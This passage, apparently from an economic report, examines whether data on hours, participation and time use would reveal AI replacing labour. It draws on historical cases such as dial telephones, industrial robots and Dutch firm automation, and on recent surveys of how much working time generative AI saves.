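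Data on hours worked would give little warning if a company replaced a whole service with AI, for example by closing its translation department, because the company would have no reason to shorten the translators' week first. Unemployment insurance claims would probably show those layoffs before any monthly series did.

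## What did earlier automation do to hours and participation?

An American in full-time work spent about 3,100 hours a year on the job in 1870. In 2000 the average American worker spent about 1,900. Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, estimate working time over this period for 14 countries. These are their figures for five of them, in hours per worker per year:

| | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1938 | 1950 | 2000 |
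|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 1,756 | 2,008 | 1,878 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,187 | 2,372 | 1,463 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 1,760 | 2,045 | 1,443 |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,200 | 2,112 | 1,653 |
| Australia | 2,792 | 2,214 | 2,186 | 2,109 | 2,023 | 1,797 |

The estimates for years before 1950 cover full-time production workers. The later ones are a country's total hours divided by its number of workers, so the spread of part-time jobs explains some of the decline in hours per worker since then.

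Machines made shorter hours possible by raising output per hour, but employers did not need workers any less. Huberman and Minns estimate from wage records for 1870 to 1900 that men worked about 1 percent less, or some 35 minutes a week, when their wages rose by 10 percent. Higher earnings let people take more time off. Politics mattered too, since hours tended to fall further in countries where voter turnout rose most.

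Falling hours would have been a poor warning of unemployment in West Germany. Annual hours there fell from 2,372 in 1950 to 1,808 in 1973, while the unemployment rate fell from about 11 percent to about 1 percent.

In the United States, annual hours fell by only 130 between 1950 and 2000, or about 3 minutes a week each year. That is too small for the CPS to detect reliably from one year to the next, since the estimates given earlier put its threshold at about 16 minutes. The only abrupt American change came in the 1930s, when the Depression and the drive to share out work cut annual hours by 560. Nearly half of that drop had been reversed by 1950.

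Workers also took much of the gain as days off. Gilmore's history of the working week for the OECD identifies holidays and the shorter week as the two main parts of the decline in hours. Huberman and Minns estimate that vacation and public holidays rose from 4 days a year in 1870 to 20 in 2000 in the United States, and from 13 to 42.5 in Germany. The CPS would miss much of any similar change today because its survey week avoids most holidays.

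### Hours per person

American workers averaged 53 hours a week in 1900 and under 38 in 2005, according to Ramey and Francis's *A Century of Work and Leisure* (2009). But weekly hours per person aged 14 and over fell by less than five, because a larger share of people had jobs by 2005. Most of that increase came from women entering paid work.

| Weekly hours per person | 1900 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
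| Paid work, men aged 25–54 | 49.4 | 36.8 |
| Paid work, women aged 25–54 | 7.9 | 26.1 |
| Paid work, everyone aged 25–54 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| Paid work, ages 14–17 | 20.7 | 2.9 |
| School and homework, ages 14–17 | 6.3 | 24.0 |
| Paid work, ages 65 and over | 19.3 | 4.2 |

(Paid work here includes unpaid work on family farms.)

People between 25 and 54 did about as much work in 2005 as in 1900, so the whole decline in work came from the young and the old. Teenagers swapped jobs for school, and older people mostly gained leisure. A fall in participation among the young can therefore mean they are studying longer.

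In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that productivity would grow four to eight times over the next century and leave people with so much leisure that filling it would become their main problem. Ramey and Francis calculate that American productivity grew 5.6 times between 1930 and 2005, while leisure per person rose by 3 percent.

### Why two studies disagree about leisure

Ramey and Francis calculate leisure as whatever remains of the week's 168 hours after other activities:

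leisure = 168 − 77 − 1.1 × (work + school) − housework

Weekly leisure is estimated here by subtracting from 168 hours the time spent on work, school and housework, another tenth of work and school time for travel, and 77 hours for sleep, meals and washing. In 2005, people aged 14 and over averaged 23.0 hours of work, 2.7 of school and 22.2 of housework, which left 40.5 hours of leisure. That was about four hours more than in 1900, when the same calculation gives 36.9.

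Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, find a larger gain in leisure in a much shorter time. They linked five national diary surveys, from 1965 to the first ATUS in 2003, and estimate that men gained roughly 6 to 9 hours of leisure a week and women 4 to 8. Men did less paid work. In an earlier draft, they report that women added about 5 hours of paid work but cut about 11 hours of housework.

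The different starting dates explain part of the disagreement. Ramey and Francis find that leisure rose by about four and a half hours between 1960 and 1980 and then fell back almost as far. But even for the same ages and years, they find a smaller gain than Aguiar and Hurst, which they attribute mainly to definitions. They count most child care as housework, while Aguiar and Hurst count it as leisure in some of their measures. Aguiar and Hurst treat meals at the workplace as work in the early surveys, which lengthens the 1965 workweek and makes the later fall in work hours look bigger. Ramey and Francis also take working hours from the CPS instead of the diaries.

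What counts as leisure is partly arbitrary. Ramey and Francis based their definition partly on a 1985 survey in which people rated how much they enjoyed various activities, and they generally left out anything people enjoyed less than their jobs. By this test, gardening is leisure but yard work is not. Such decisions can shift the result by several hours a week, whereas generative AI saved the average worker about half an hour a week in late 2024. An economist looking for AI's effect in leisure would need to choose the categories before seeing the data.

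We would learn little about particular workers from even a perfectly measured trend, because gains and losses cancel out in an average. If one worker in 50 loses all 40 hours of her weekly work and the other 49 each work 49 minutes more a week, average hours stay the same. A trend that everyone shares also provides no comparison group. Economists have learned more about displacement from cases in which a machine reached some places or firms before others.

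### Telephone operators

In 1920, about 2 percent of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Over the next two decades AT&T, which ran most of the network, replaced many of them with mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find out when each city switched to dial telephone service. They concentrated on 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched on one day. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched. Feigenbaum and Gross then used census records to compare the change in women's work in those cities with the change elsewhere. The number of telephone operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after a city switched.

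The women who already had these jobs were harder to track, because most of them married and changed their names. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had built on the website FamilySearch to follow about 27,500 operators from one census to the next. They compared these operators with other working women of similar age and background who had lived in the same neighborhood.

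| Ten years later | Effect of the switch to dial |
|---|---|
| Still an operator for a telephone company | −8 percentage points |
| Still working, all ages | −4 points |
| Still working, women who had been over 25 | −7 points |
| In a lower-paying occupation, among those still working | +10 points |

Most young operators would have left within ten years anyway, and AT&T's internal memos reported turnover of up to 40 percent a year. Operators over 25 had more to lose because the job was a career for many of them. More than half of the fall in operator jobs among these older women came from those who stopped working.

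The study counts a woman as working if she was in the labor force and reported an occupation, so the count could include women looking for jobs. The drop is therefore closer to a fall in participation than a rise in unemployment. It was also far too small to show up in national figures. Even if every exchange in the country had switched and 4 percent of all operators had left the labor force as a result, the female labor force would have shrunk by less than 0.1 percent.

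Some operators did become unemployed first. A 1933 report by the Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 worked elsewhere, for example in shops, offices and private switchboards, and the other 27 were not working. Many of those with new jobs had spent time out of work and earned less than before.

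#### The women who came after them

Girls who grew up after the switch found other work. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who worked rose by only 0.03 percentage points. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, so the study covers the group that had held most of the jobs. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share of typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 and the share of waitresses by 0.8. The new mix of occupations paid about 1 percent less.

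The standard error of that 0.03 is 0.43 points, even with full census counts rather than a sample, so such effects are hard to detect. The switch removed operator jobs equal to 0.66 percent of all women in the group. If none of the women who missed out had found other work, the employment rate would have fallen by 0.66 points, which still would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

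Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for the women who would have been telephone operators. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not hired secretaries before. Employment recovered less in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had left little demand for labor. Because many of these women went into office work, this episode may be a poor guide to what would happen if AI affected many office occupations at once.

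#### How much notice there was

Telephone operators could not have learned from labor statistics in time that automation threatened their jobs. The census came only once every ten years, and the national count of operators rose even as dial telephones spread. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930. Almost a third of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1930, but the network was growing so fast that it still needed more operators. The count fell only in the 1930s, to 153,000 in 1940.

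The operators' ages changed sooner. Young white American-born women made up 69 percent of operators in 1920, 59 percent in 1930 and 28 percent in 1940. An official who noticed the first drop might have guessed that companies needed fewer beginners, but would have had only two censuses as evidence.

Participation rates would have been a misleading sign of how dial telephones affected young women's work. Between 1920 and 1940, the share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 20 who worked fell from 45 to 28 percent, mainly because more of them finished high school. Among those aged 21 to 25, the share rose from 41 to 45 percent. Both changes were many times larger than any that dial telephones could have caused.

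The useful warning came from the company's plans. The company took two to three years to prepare an exchange, because it had to get regulatory approval, install equipment, hand out new telephones and print new directories. Local newspapers nearly always reported the change. Anyone who followed these preparations could have known months or even years ahead which women would lose their jobs.

Nationally, the notice was even longer. AT&T's engineers recommended mechanical switching for large cities in 1917, and the last exchange changed over in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the change took so long because many other parts of the business depended on operators and because the machines paid off only in larger markets. Both reasons could also slow AI down, although a firm can buy access to an AI model without replacing physical equipment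 as AT&T had to.

Nobody knows whether the companies shortened operators' shifts before automating, because the census first collected weekly hours in 1940. It also keeps names confidential for 72 years, so researchers could not follow individual women between the 1930 and 1940 censuses until 2012.

### Industrial robots

Robots spread through factories without a single changeover day, so economists have studied them by comparing places. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compare American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. In simplified form, they measure how exposed each zone was to robots as:

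exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

The measure of exposure to robots uses robot growth in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them, so a local problem such as a failing car plant cannot affect the measure.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each additional robot per thousand workers lowers a commuting zone's employment-population ratio by about 0.4 percentage points compared with other zones. Suppose car makers provide 20 percent of a zone's jobs, and the car industry adds 15 robots per thousand workers while other industries add none. The zone's exposure is then 3 robots per thousand workers, so its ratio would fall by about 1.2 points relative to other zones, or about 600 jobs if it has 50,000 adults.

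The national effect is smaller, about 0.2 points, because other places gain from cheaper goods. That is still a loss of roughly three jobs per robot. A drop of 0.2 points is 2 jobs per thousand adults. Because about 60 percent of adults are employed, one robot per thousand workers is 0.6 robots per thousand adults.

American firms added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, which lowered the national employment-population ratio by about 0.2 percentage points, a change too small for the CPS to detect reliably. Local CPS figures would not have helped much, because at its current size the survey would interview about a dozen households a month in a town of 50,000 adults. Acemoglu and Restrepo relied on the census and other large surveys, and the first draft of their paper appeared in 2017, ten years after the period it covers ended.

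In *Robots and Nonparticipation in the US*, Benjamin Lerch compares local labor markets and finds that much of the employment decline caused by robots came from people leaving the labor force. The unemployment rate does not count these people. It averaged 4.6 percent in 2007, a level that most economists considered healthy.

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that robots had no significant effect on total employment, though the share of work done by low-skilled workers fell. This result and Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding of local job losses can both be right, because an industry can keep its total hours while particular towns lose jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate is less certain than their local one because it depends on a model of how much commuting zones gain from each other's robots.

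#### Germany

Germany uses many more robots per worker than the United States, but the robots did not reduce its total employment. Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Südekum and Nicole Wößner estimate in *German Robots* (2017) that each robot removed two manufacturing jobs. That adds up to about 275,000 jobs between 1994 and 2014, or 23 percent of the decline in German manufacturing employment. New jobs in services offset the entire loss.

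Workers who already had factory jobs were more likely to stay with their employer if their industry adopted robots, often in a different role and for lower pay. The loss of factory jobs came from manufacturers hiring fewer young people. The published version, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), adds that young people responded by choosing university over vocational training.

Neither unemployment nor total employment would have given a German official any warning. Participation could even have been misleading, since it falls temporarily among young people when they spend longer at university. The most useful series would have been the number of young people starting work in manufacturing, which German employers' social security records could in principle have shown each year. This measure resembles the current American evidence on workers aged 22 to 25. But manufacturing employment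 was also falling for other reasons, including foreign competition, so the decline in hiring alone could not have shown that robots were responsible.

### Dutch firms that automated

*Automatic Reaction* (2019), by James Bessen, Maarten Goos, Anna Salomons and Wiljan van den Berge, uses Dutch records for 2000 to 2016 to study what happens to workers when their own employer automates, which comparisons between towns can't show. Dutch firms across private industries outside finance report what they pay other companies for automation services. The economists identified years when a firm's automation spending, as a share of its costs, was at least three times its usual level. They then compared its workers with similar workers at firms that had such a jump several years later.

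Later adopters are a sensible comparison group because firms that automate tend to be larger and grow faster than those that never do. The comparison still assumes that the exact year of a jump is unrelated to other changes at the firm, such as a new owner who both buys software and cuts staff.

Workers who had been at a firm for at least three years became more likely to leave after a jump in its spending on automation. Over five years they lost roughly a tenth of one year's wages. Their daily pay hardly changed, so the loss came from days without a job. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only part of it, and some workers retired early. Older workers and those with long service lost the most.

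A tenth of a year's wages is the pay for about 26 working days, or roughly five days a year over five years. If one worker in 20 were at a firm that had recently automated, average national working time would fall by about 0.1 percent, or two to three minutes a week, which no monthly survey could detect. The economists stress that the losses were gradual compared with those after a mass layoff.

The jump in spending came before most of the losses, so an official who could see it would have had time to help many of the workers. Nobody could see it at the time, because the statistics office collected the spending figures after each year had ended and the researchers later had to link them to individual workers' records. The Dutch data count days in employment, so, like the census records on operators, they can't show whether anyone worked shorter days before leaving.

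### The men who left the labor force

The participation rate of American men aged 25 to 54 is the one series whose long decline was published monthly as it happened. It fell from 98 percent in 1954 to 88 percent in 2016, according to *The Long-Term Decline in Prime-Age Male Labor Force Participation* (2016), a report by the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president.

The unemployment rate did not reflect the decline in participation among men aged 25 to 54. Unemployment averaged 3.5 percent in 1969 and 3.7 percent in 2019, while these men's participation rate fell from about 96 percent to about 89 percent. The combined rate for men and women rose until the late 1990s because so many women had entered the labor force.

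The decline was also slow, at about one percentage point every six years. One point is the smallest change that the CPS can reliably detect between two single months for this group, so someone who compared one month with the same month two years earlier would usually have missed the decline. Yearly averages are more precise, and over a decade or two they made the trend clear. Anyone who followed them could have known by the 1970s that men were leaving the labor force, but it would have been much harder to know why.

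#### Demand or supply

Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney reviewed the evidence on men and women from 1999 to 2018 in *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio* (2020). Population aging explains a good part of the fall in the ratio. They conclude that the largest measurable causes within age groups were competition from Chinese imports and, to a lesser extent, the spread of robots, both of which reduced employers' demand for workers. Rising enrollment in disability insurance mattered less, and higher minimum wages and the growing number of people with prison records had small effects. They thought the evidence on several other possible causes was too thin to judge.

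The main reason to think that demand for less-educated men's labor fell is that their pay fell relative to that of college graduates. If these men had left the labor force because they wanted to do something else, employers would have had to offer more to attract those who remained. Their participation also fell relative to that of graduates, as the Council of Economic Advisers showed. In 1964, 97 percent of men with a high school education or less were in the labor force, against 98 percent of college graduates. By 2015 the figures were 83 and 94 percent.

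Time diaries show a matching split by education. In 1965, people with more and less education had about the same amount of leisure. By 2003, leisure had increased at all education levels, but most among the less educated. Aguiar and Hurst, who found this pattern, describe it as the mirror image of growing pay inequality. It fits weaker demand for less-educated workers, though diaries alone can't show whether people chose the extra free time.

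In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2017), Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Erik Hurst proposed that some young men chose to work less. Men aged 21 to 30 had cut their working hours more than older men since the early 2000s. In the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), these young men had also moved much of their free time into video games and other recreational computer use.

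People may play more games simply because they are out of work, not because games have become more attractive. To separate the two explanations, the economists estimated how much each activity normally grows when people have more free time. Suppose gaming usually grows by 10 percent when leisure grows by 5 percent. If leisure rises by 5 percent and gaming by 50 percent, the extra free time explains only a fifth of the increase in gaming, and the rest suggests that games had become more attractive. The economists call an activity that grows faster than total leisure a leisure luxury. Improvements in such an activity give people the strongest reason to want more free time.

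By this method, better games and computers explain about half of the increase in young men's leisure since 2004. The predicted fall in their working hours is 1.5 to 3 percent, which is 38 to 79 percent of the difference between the fall in young men's hours and the smaller fall in older men's.

The estimate depends on how well the researchers could separate the effect of better games from that of a worse job market. Their period includes the Great Recession, which hit young men hard, and a man who finds no work for a year may also learn to enjoy games more. Games also can't explain why participation fell among men of all ages from the 1950s to the 1990s. It is more plausible that they added to the decline in one age group than that they were the main cause of the long decline.

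This dispute matters for AI because AI could lower young people's participation in both ways at once, by removing entry-level jobs and by making staying at home more appealing through AI companions and games. Time-use diaries could help separate the two effects, but it would take a long time. The gaming study needed more than a decade of diaries to follow one age group.

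## How much working time does AI save, and where does it go?

When AI takes over part of a job, the time needed to do the work changes first. Official figures on hours and jobs will probably stay the same until the employer shortens the week or leaves a vacancy unfilled. Saved time is therefore the earliest sign of AI replacing labor, although surveys of workers miss anyone whose whole job has gone.

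Economists nearly always measure saved time by asking workers to estimate it. Time-use diaries alone can't measure it because they record only what people did, not what they would have done without AI.

### What workers report

The main American series comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick, Blandin and Deming run online every quarter with workers aged 18 to 64. The researchers ask people how many hours they worked last week. They then ask those who used generative AI for their job to imagine having had no access to it that week, and to estimate "how many additional hours of work" they would have needed to get the same amount done (St. Louis Fed, *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, 2025). The answer options range from less than one hour to more than four, and people who didn't use AI count as saving no time.

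According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, AI saved 1.41 percent of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.17 percent in the second quarter of 2026. At an average of 39 hours a week, the latest figure comes to:

0.0217 × 39 hours × 60 ≈ 51 minutes per worker per week

The time AI saves is up from about half an hour in late 2024. Across the 163.6 million Americans with jobs, 2.17 percent of working hours equals the work of about 3.5 million people.

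Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who used generative AI for their job in a given week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Dividing total savings by the share of users gives about 5.5 percent of each user's hours in 2026, close to the 5.4 percent reported for late 2024. Most of the growth in total savings has therefore come from more people using AI, not from each user saving more. The survey's answer options may hide some growth in savings per user, because someone whose savings rose from 5 hours to 15 would give the same answer both times.

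The Census Bureau put a similar question to workers in March 2026. U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that 55 percent of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks, and 70 percent of those had used it in the previous week. That makes 38.5 percent of all workers, almost the same share as in the Real-Time Population Survey. These are their estimates of the time AI saved them:

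| Time saved last week | Share of last week's AI users |
|---|---|
| More than four hours | 15% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| None | 10% |
| AI made the work take longer | 3% |

If people in the top group each saved five to eight hours, the average for all workers is 42 to 53 minutes a week.

In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found larger savings, distributed very unevenly. They surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, including 20,275 workers. A third of the workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9 percent who saved eight hours or more accounted for over half of all hours saved. In information and technology, 74 percent of workers saved at least an hour a week, compared with 20 percent in hospitality.

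Substitution is most likely to go further in jobs where workers save much more than the average of 51 minutes a week. An employer can hardly reorganize a job around 51 minutes, but a worker who saves eight hours a week frees a full working day, and five such workers together free as many hours as one full-time job.

Only 25 percent of workers aged 18 to 24 saved an hour or more, against 39 percent of those aged 25 to 44. That is surprising, since the payroll evidence of lost jobs is strongest for the young. One possible explanation is that experienced staff now use AI for work they would have given to a beginner. Senior workers would then report the time saved, while a survey of workers would miss the beginners who were never hired.

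### Why the estimates differ

The European Central Bank's estimates are higher. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports on the bank's survey of about 20,000 people in 11 euro-area countries. The median user saved three hours a week, or 7.7 percent of working time. Since 48.8 percent of workers both used AI and saved time with it, the bank's economists estimate that the workforce as a whole saved about 3.8 percent of its working time.

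The lowest recent figure comes from South Korea. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. People who had used generative AI in the previous week worked 3.8 percent less because of it, which is 1.4 percent across all workers. The table converts each survey's result into minutes, using the 39-hour week for the American and Korean percentages:

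| Survey | Date | Average saving across all workers, per week |
|---|---|---|
| Korean survey by Suh and Oh | May–June 2025 | About 33 minutes |
| Census Bureau | March 2026 | 42 to 53 minutes |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Second quarter of 2026 | 51 minutes |
| Northeastern University survey by Lazer and colleagues | June–August 2026 | At least 58 minutes |
| European Central Bank | 2026 | 88 minutes |

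The true average must be higher than the Northeastern figure, which assumes that the 9 percent of workers who saved at least eight hours saved exactly eight, and that the other 24 percent who saved at least one hour saved exactly one.

Part of the spread comes from how the survey questions were asked. Suh and Oh asked about each of a worker's main tasks separately and found that about half of users saved time, whereas the European survey implies that about 94 percent did. People who consider one task at a time are probably less likely to report savings based on a general feeling of speed. The order of questions also matters, since Bick and his colleagues had to revise their 2024 results after changing it.

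The European estimate is the median user's saving multiplied by the share of workers who save time. Using the mean would give a higher estimate, because most users save a moderate amount and a few save a great deal.

The samples also differ. Lazer and colleagues used an online panel that people join by choice, with quotas to match each state's population by age, gender and race. People who answer online surveys may well use AI more than others of the same age and education. In the Census Bureau's survey, only about 6 percent of all workers reported saving more than four hours, yet 9 percent in the Northeastern survey reported eight or more. OpenAI reported savings of 40 to 60 minutes a day in its own survey of 9,000 workers at 100 companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025). That is over three hours a week, but it covers workers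 at chosen companies, not the whole workforce.

### Time that turns into breaks

The Korean survey is the most useful for finding out where the time goes, because Suh and Oh asked about more than the time saved. Workers reported their total weekly hours and the hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. They then estimated how AI had changed the hours they spent on each task, and how much they now produced relative to a pre-AI output of 100.

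People who saved more time did not report a larger rise in output. The correlation was 0.008, and there was still no relationship after adjusting for age, education, occupation and industry. Users spent 1.3 percentage points more of their work time on breaks and idleness, or about six minutes in an eight-hour day. Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gains mainly as on-the-job leisure. Workers who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output was the same.

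The figures are weaker evidence for "mainly" than this summary suggests. If people had spent as long at work as before, a 3.8 percent cut in active hours would have raised the idle share by roughly three points, but it rose by 1.3. The remaining time may have gone into shorter days or other work.

The low correlation also comes partly from how Suh and Oh measured saved time. The analyst's four-hour report now takes one hour. If she writes four reports in that time, she would say that she saved no time and that her output rose sharply. If she writes one and stops, she would say that she saved three hours and that her output didn't rise. In a sample with both kinds of worker, saved time and output need not rise together even if AI makes everyone more productive. The result shows that people don't usually use the time freed from a task to produce more of the same output, but it doesn't show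 that AI leaves output unchanged.

The survey also took place only once, so it relies on respondents' memories to measure change and can't show whether breaks grew before hours fell. Still, a salaried worker whose boss expects the same amount of work as last year has a reason to keep quiet about finishing early.

### Time that turns into more work

Other surveys suggest that employers often notice. Among workers who told Lazer and colleagues that almost everyone at their workplace uses AI, 66 percent said their employer had expected more from them since AI became available, compared with 25 percent where only a few people use it. Demanding employers may also push staff to use AI, so the difference doesn't prove that AI caused the extra demands.

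Hubstaff, which sells employee time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time computer workers in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that 46 percent of AI users in the poll said they had to handle more work after they started using it, and 26 percent put saved time into extra tasks. A survey by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos suggests that the content of jobs is also changing. The National CIO Review's *Workplace AI Growth Continues Despite Limited System Change* reports that AI had replaced some tasks for 27 percent of people who used it at work, and 21 percent had taken on tasks they would not have done without it.

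Some of the time AI saves goes to tasks that AI creates. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, such as accounting and journalism. Fortune (2025) reports that users saved about 3 percent of their time, or roughly an hour a week. Tech.co's *Study* adds that in many cases AI created new tasks that used up the time it had saved. Checking AI's output is probably one of them. The software company Workday estimates that nearly 40 percent of saved time goes to correcting and redoing AI's output, according to The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week*. Workday surveyed business leaders, who may not know exactly how their staff spend their time.

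In Gallup's report *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent AI users say they spend less time searching for information and writing, but most report no change in the time they spend collaborating with others. Workers who spend most of their week in meetings therefore have little time to gain.

Few managers so far report the rise in output per hour that should follow if workers used all the saved time to produce more. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity at their firm over the previous three years, though on average the executives expected it to add 1.4 percent over the next three. Workers may be spending the saved time on breaks, checking and extra tasks of little value.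 The gains may also be too small for executives to notice, since a saving of 2 percent of hours is less than the change in most firms' output in an ordinary year.

### Time saved at home

People also use AI for unpaid tasks such as planning a trip or filling in a form. These uses provide some of the best evidence on how people spend the time AI saves them when no employer can claim it, though they don't replace paid labor.

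Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied browsing records from home computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They scored each household by how much of its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, went to sites that do things a chatbot can also do. A household whose score was one standard deviation higher was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. They estimated ChatGPT's effect from the changes in browsing that went with this predicted difference in use. Directly comparing households with and without ChatGPT would mislead, because someone who starts a course or loses a job might take up ChatGPT and change their browsing for the same reason.

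ChatGPT did not change how much time households spent on productive online activities, even counting the time spent using it, but it multiplied their leisure browsing by roughly 4.5 (about 150 log points). People mostly used it during productive tasks such as research, education or job hunting. Blank and colleagues infer that it made these tasks about twice as efficient and that people spent the time they saved on leisure.

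The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The 4.5-fold increase among adopters is inferred from households with higher scores doing only about 4 percent more leisure browsing, with an adoption rate 2.5 points higher. The method scales that difference up by a factor of 40, and it would equally magnify the effect of anything else that changed these households' browsing since 2021, when the pandemic was keeping many people at home. The data also leave out phones and everything people do offline, so some of the extra leisure on computers may have replaced other leisure.

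Home use of AI makes time diaries harder to interpret. If AI speeds up errands, leisure in the ATUS could rise without anyone losing paid work. And if AI speeds up job applications, the time people spend looking for work could fall even as more of them look.

### What would show up first

Officially measured working hours stay flat whether workers use the time they save for breaks or for extra tasks. Time-use diaries that recorded breaks and individual tasks separately could therefore show a change before the monthly surveys do.

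Of the time AI saves at work, the ATUS could show only the part spent on breaks, because it records every task at work as working. Saving 51 minutes a week amounts to about 10 minutes per working day. If workers spent all of that time idle and reported it, average idle time at the workplace would rise from the 34 minutes found in earlier diaries to about 44. This 10-minute rise would exceed the six or seven minutes that the survey can reliably detect. If American users increased their idle time only as much as Korean users did, the average across all employees would rise by about two and a half minutes, which the survey would probably miss.

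No American survey regularly records how long people spend on each task at work. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of working time spent on each of nearly 18,000 tasks. They took the frequency of each task from O*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations, and asked language models which of two tasks takes longer to do once. They then calculated durations that fit these rankings and add up to a typical working day. The results change which jobs AI appears to affect. For example, an earlier method found that AI could help with 44 percent of a massage therapist's tasks, but those tasks take up only 16 percent of the therapist's time.

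These estimates can't replace a time-use diary, because the method requires every occupation's tasks to fill the whole workday and so can't detect idle time.

### Can people tell how much time AI saves them?

Workers may be wrong about how much time AI saves them. In a trial in early 2025, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them faster. If many office workers make the same mistake, AI slows down far more than the 3 percent of users who told the Census Bureau that it had.

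People also overestimate how much time AI saves on simple tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), they expected a short task to take 99 seconds without AI and 43 seconds with it, a saving of about 56 seconds. The task actually took 94 seconds without AI and 86 with it, and the difference of about 7 seconds was not statistically significant. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports an almost identical result, with the actual time nearly a minute above the prediction.

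If workers overstated their savings that badly, the 51 minutes would shrink to about seven. This is probably too pessimistic. The participants were predicting how long brief tasks would take, while survey respondents look back on a week of work with a tool that many of them know well. Timed studies of other kinds of work have also found large savings:

| Work | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Professional writing tasks | −40% |
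| One self-contained programming task | −56% |
| Experienced programmers' own projects, early 2025 | +19% |
| Some of the same programmers, from August 2025 | −18% (between −38% and +9%) |
| Newly recruited programmers, from August 2025 | −4% (between −15% and +9%) |

The writing result comes from a speech by Philip Lane of the European Central Bank, which the Bank for International Settlements published in 2026. He also cites a study of more than 5,000 customer support agents, who resolved 15 percent more issues per hour with an AI assistant.

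The last two rows come from a follow-up trial that METR (2026) now considers unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of them held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the trial missed the work where AI helps most. Some also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR thinks AI now speeds these programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but can't say by how much.

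Workers surveyed in mid-2026 used AI in 6.3 percent of their hours and reported saving 2.2 percent of their hours, or about 21 minutes for every hour of use. If so, work that now takes an hour with AI would have taken 81 minutes without it, so AI cut the time by about a quarter. That is well within the range of the timed experiments, but the range is so wide that this only mildly supports the survey answers.

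A clock can mislead as well. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who need 90 minutes to write a brief by hand. One has AI draft it, finds two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other doesn't check and finishes in six. A survey would credit the second analyst with more saved time, but somebody else will have to deal with the errors. Lijo suggests working out the cost per error at which a tool stops being worthwhile:

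break-even cost = time saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix. Self-reported time savings rarely account for these fixes, because they are often made by someone else or in a later week.

Even accurate reports of time saved can overstate how much labor AI replaces. A researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. She reports saving nine hours, but she would never have built the chart without AI, so AI did not reduce anyone's work by nine hours. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI's effect on both the value and the speed of their work, partly because the two effects can differ when people choose different tasks.

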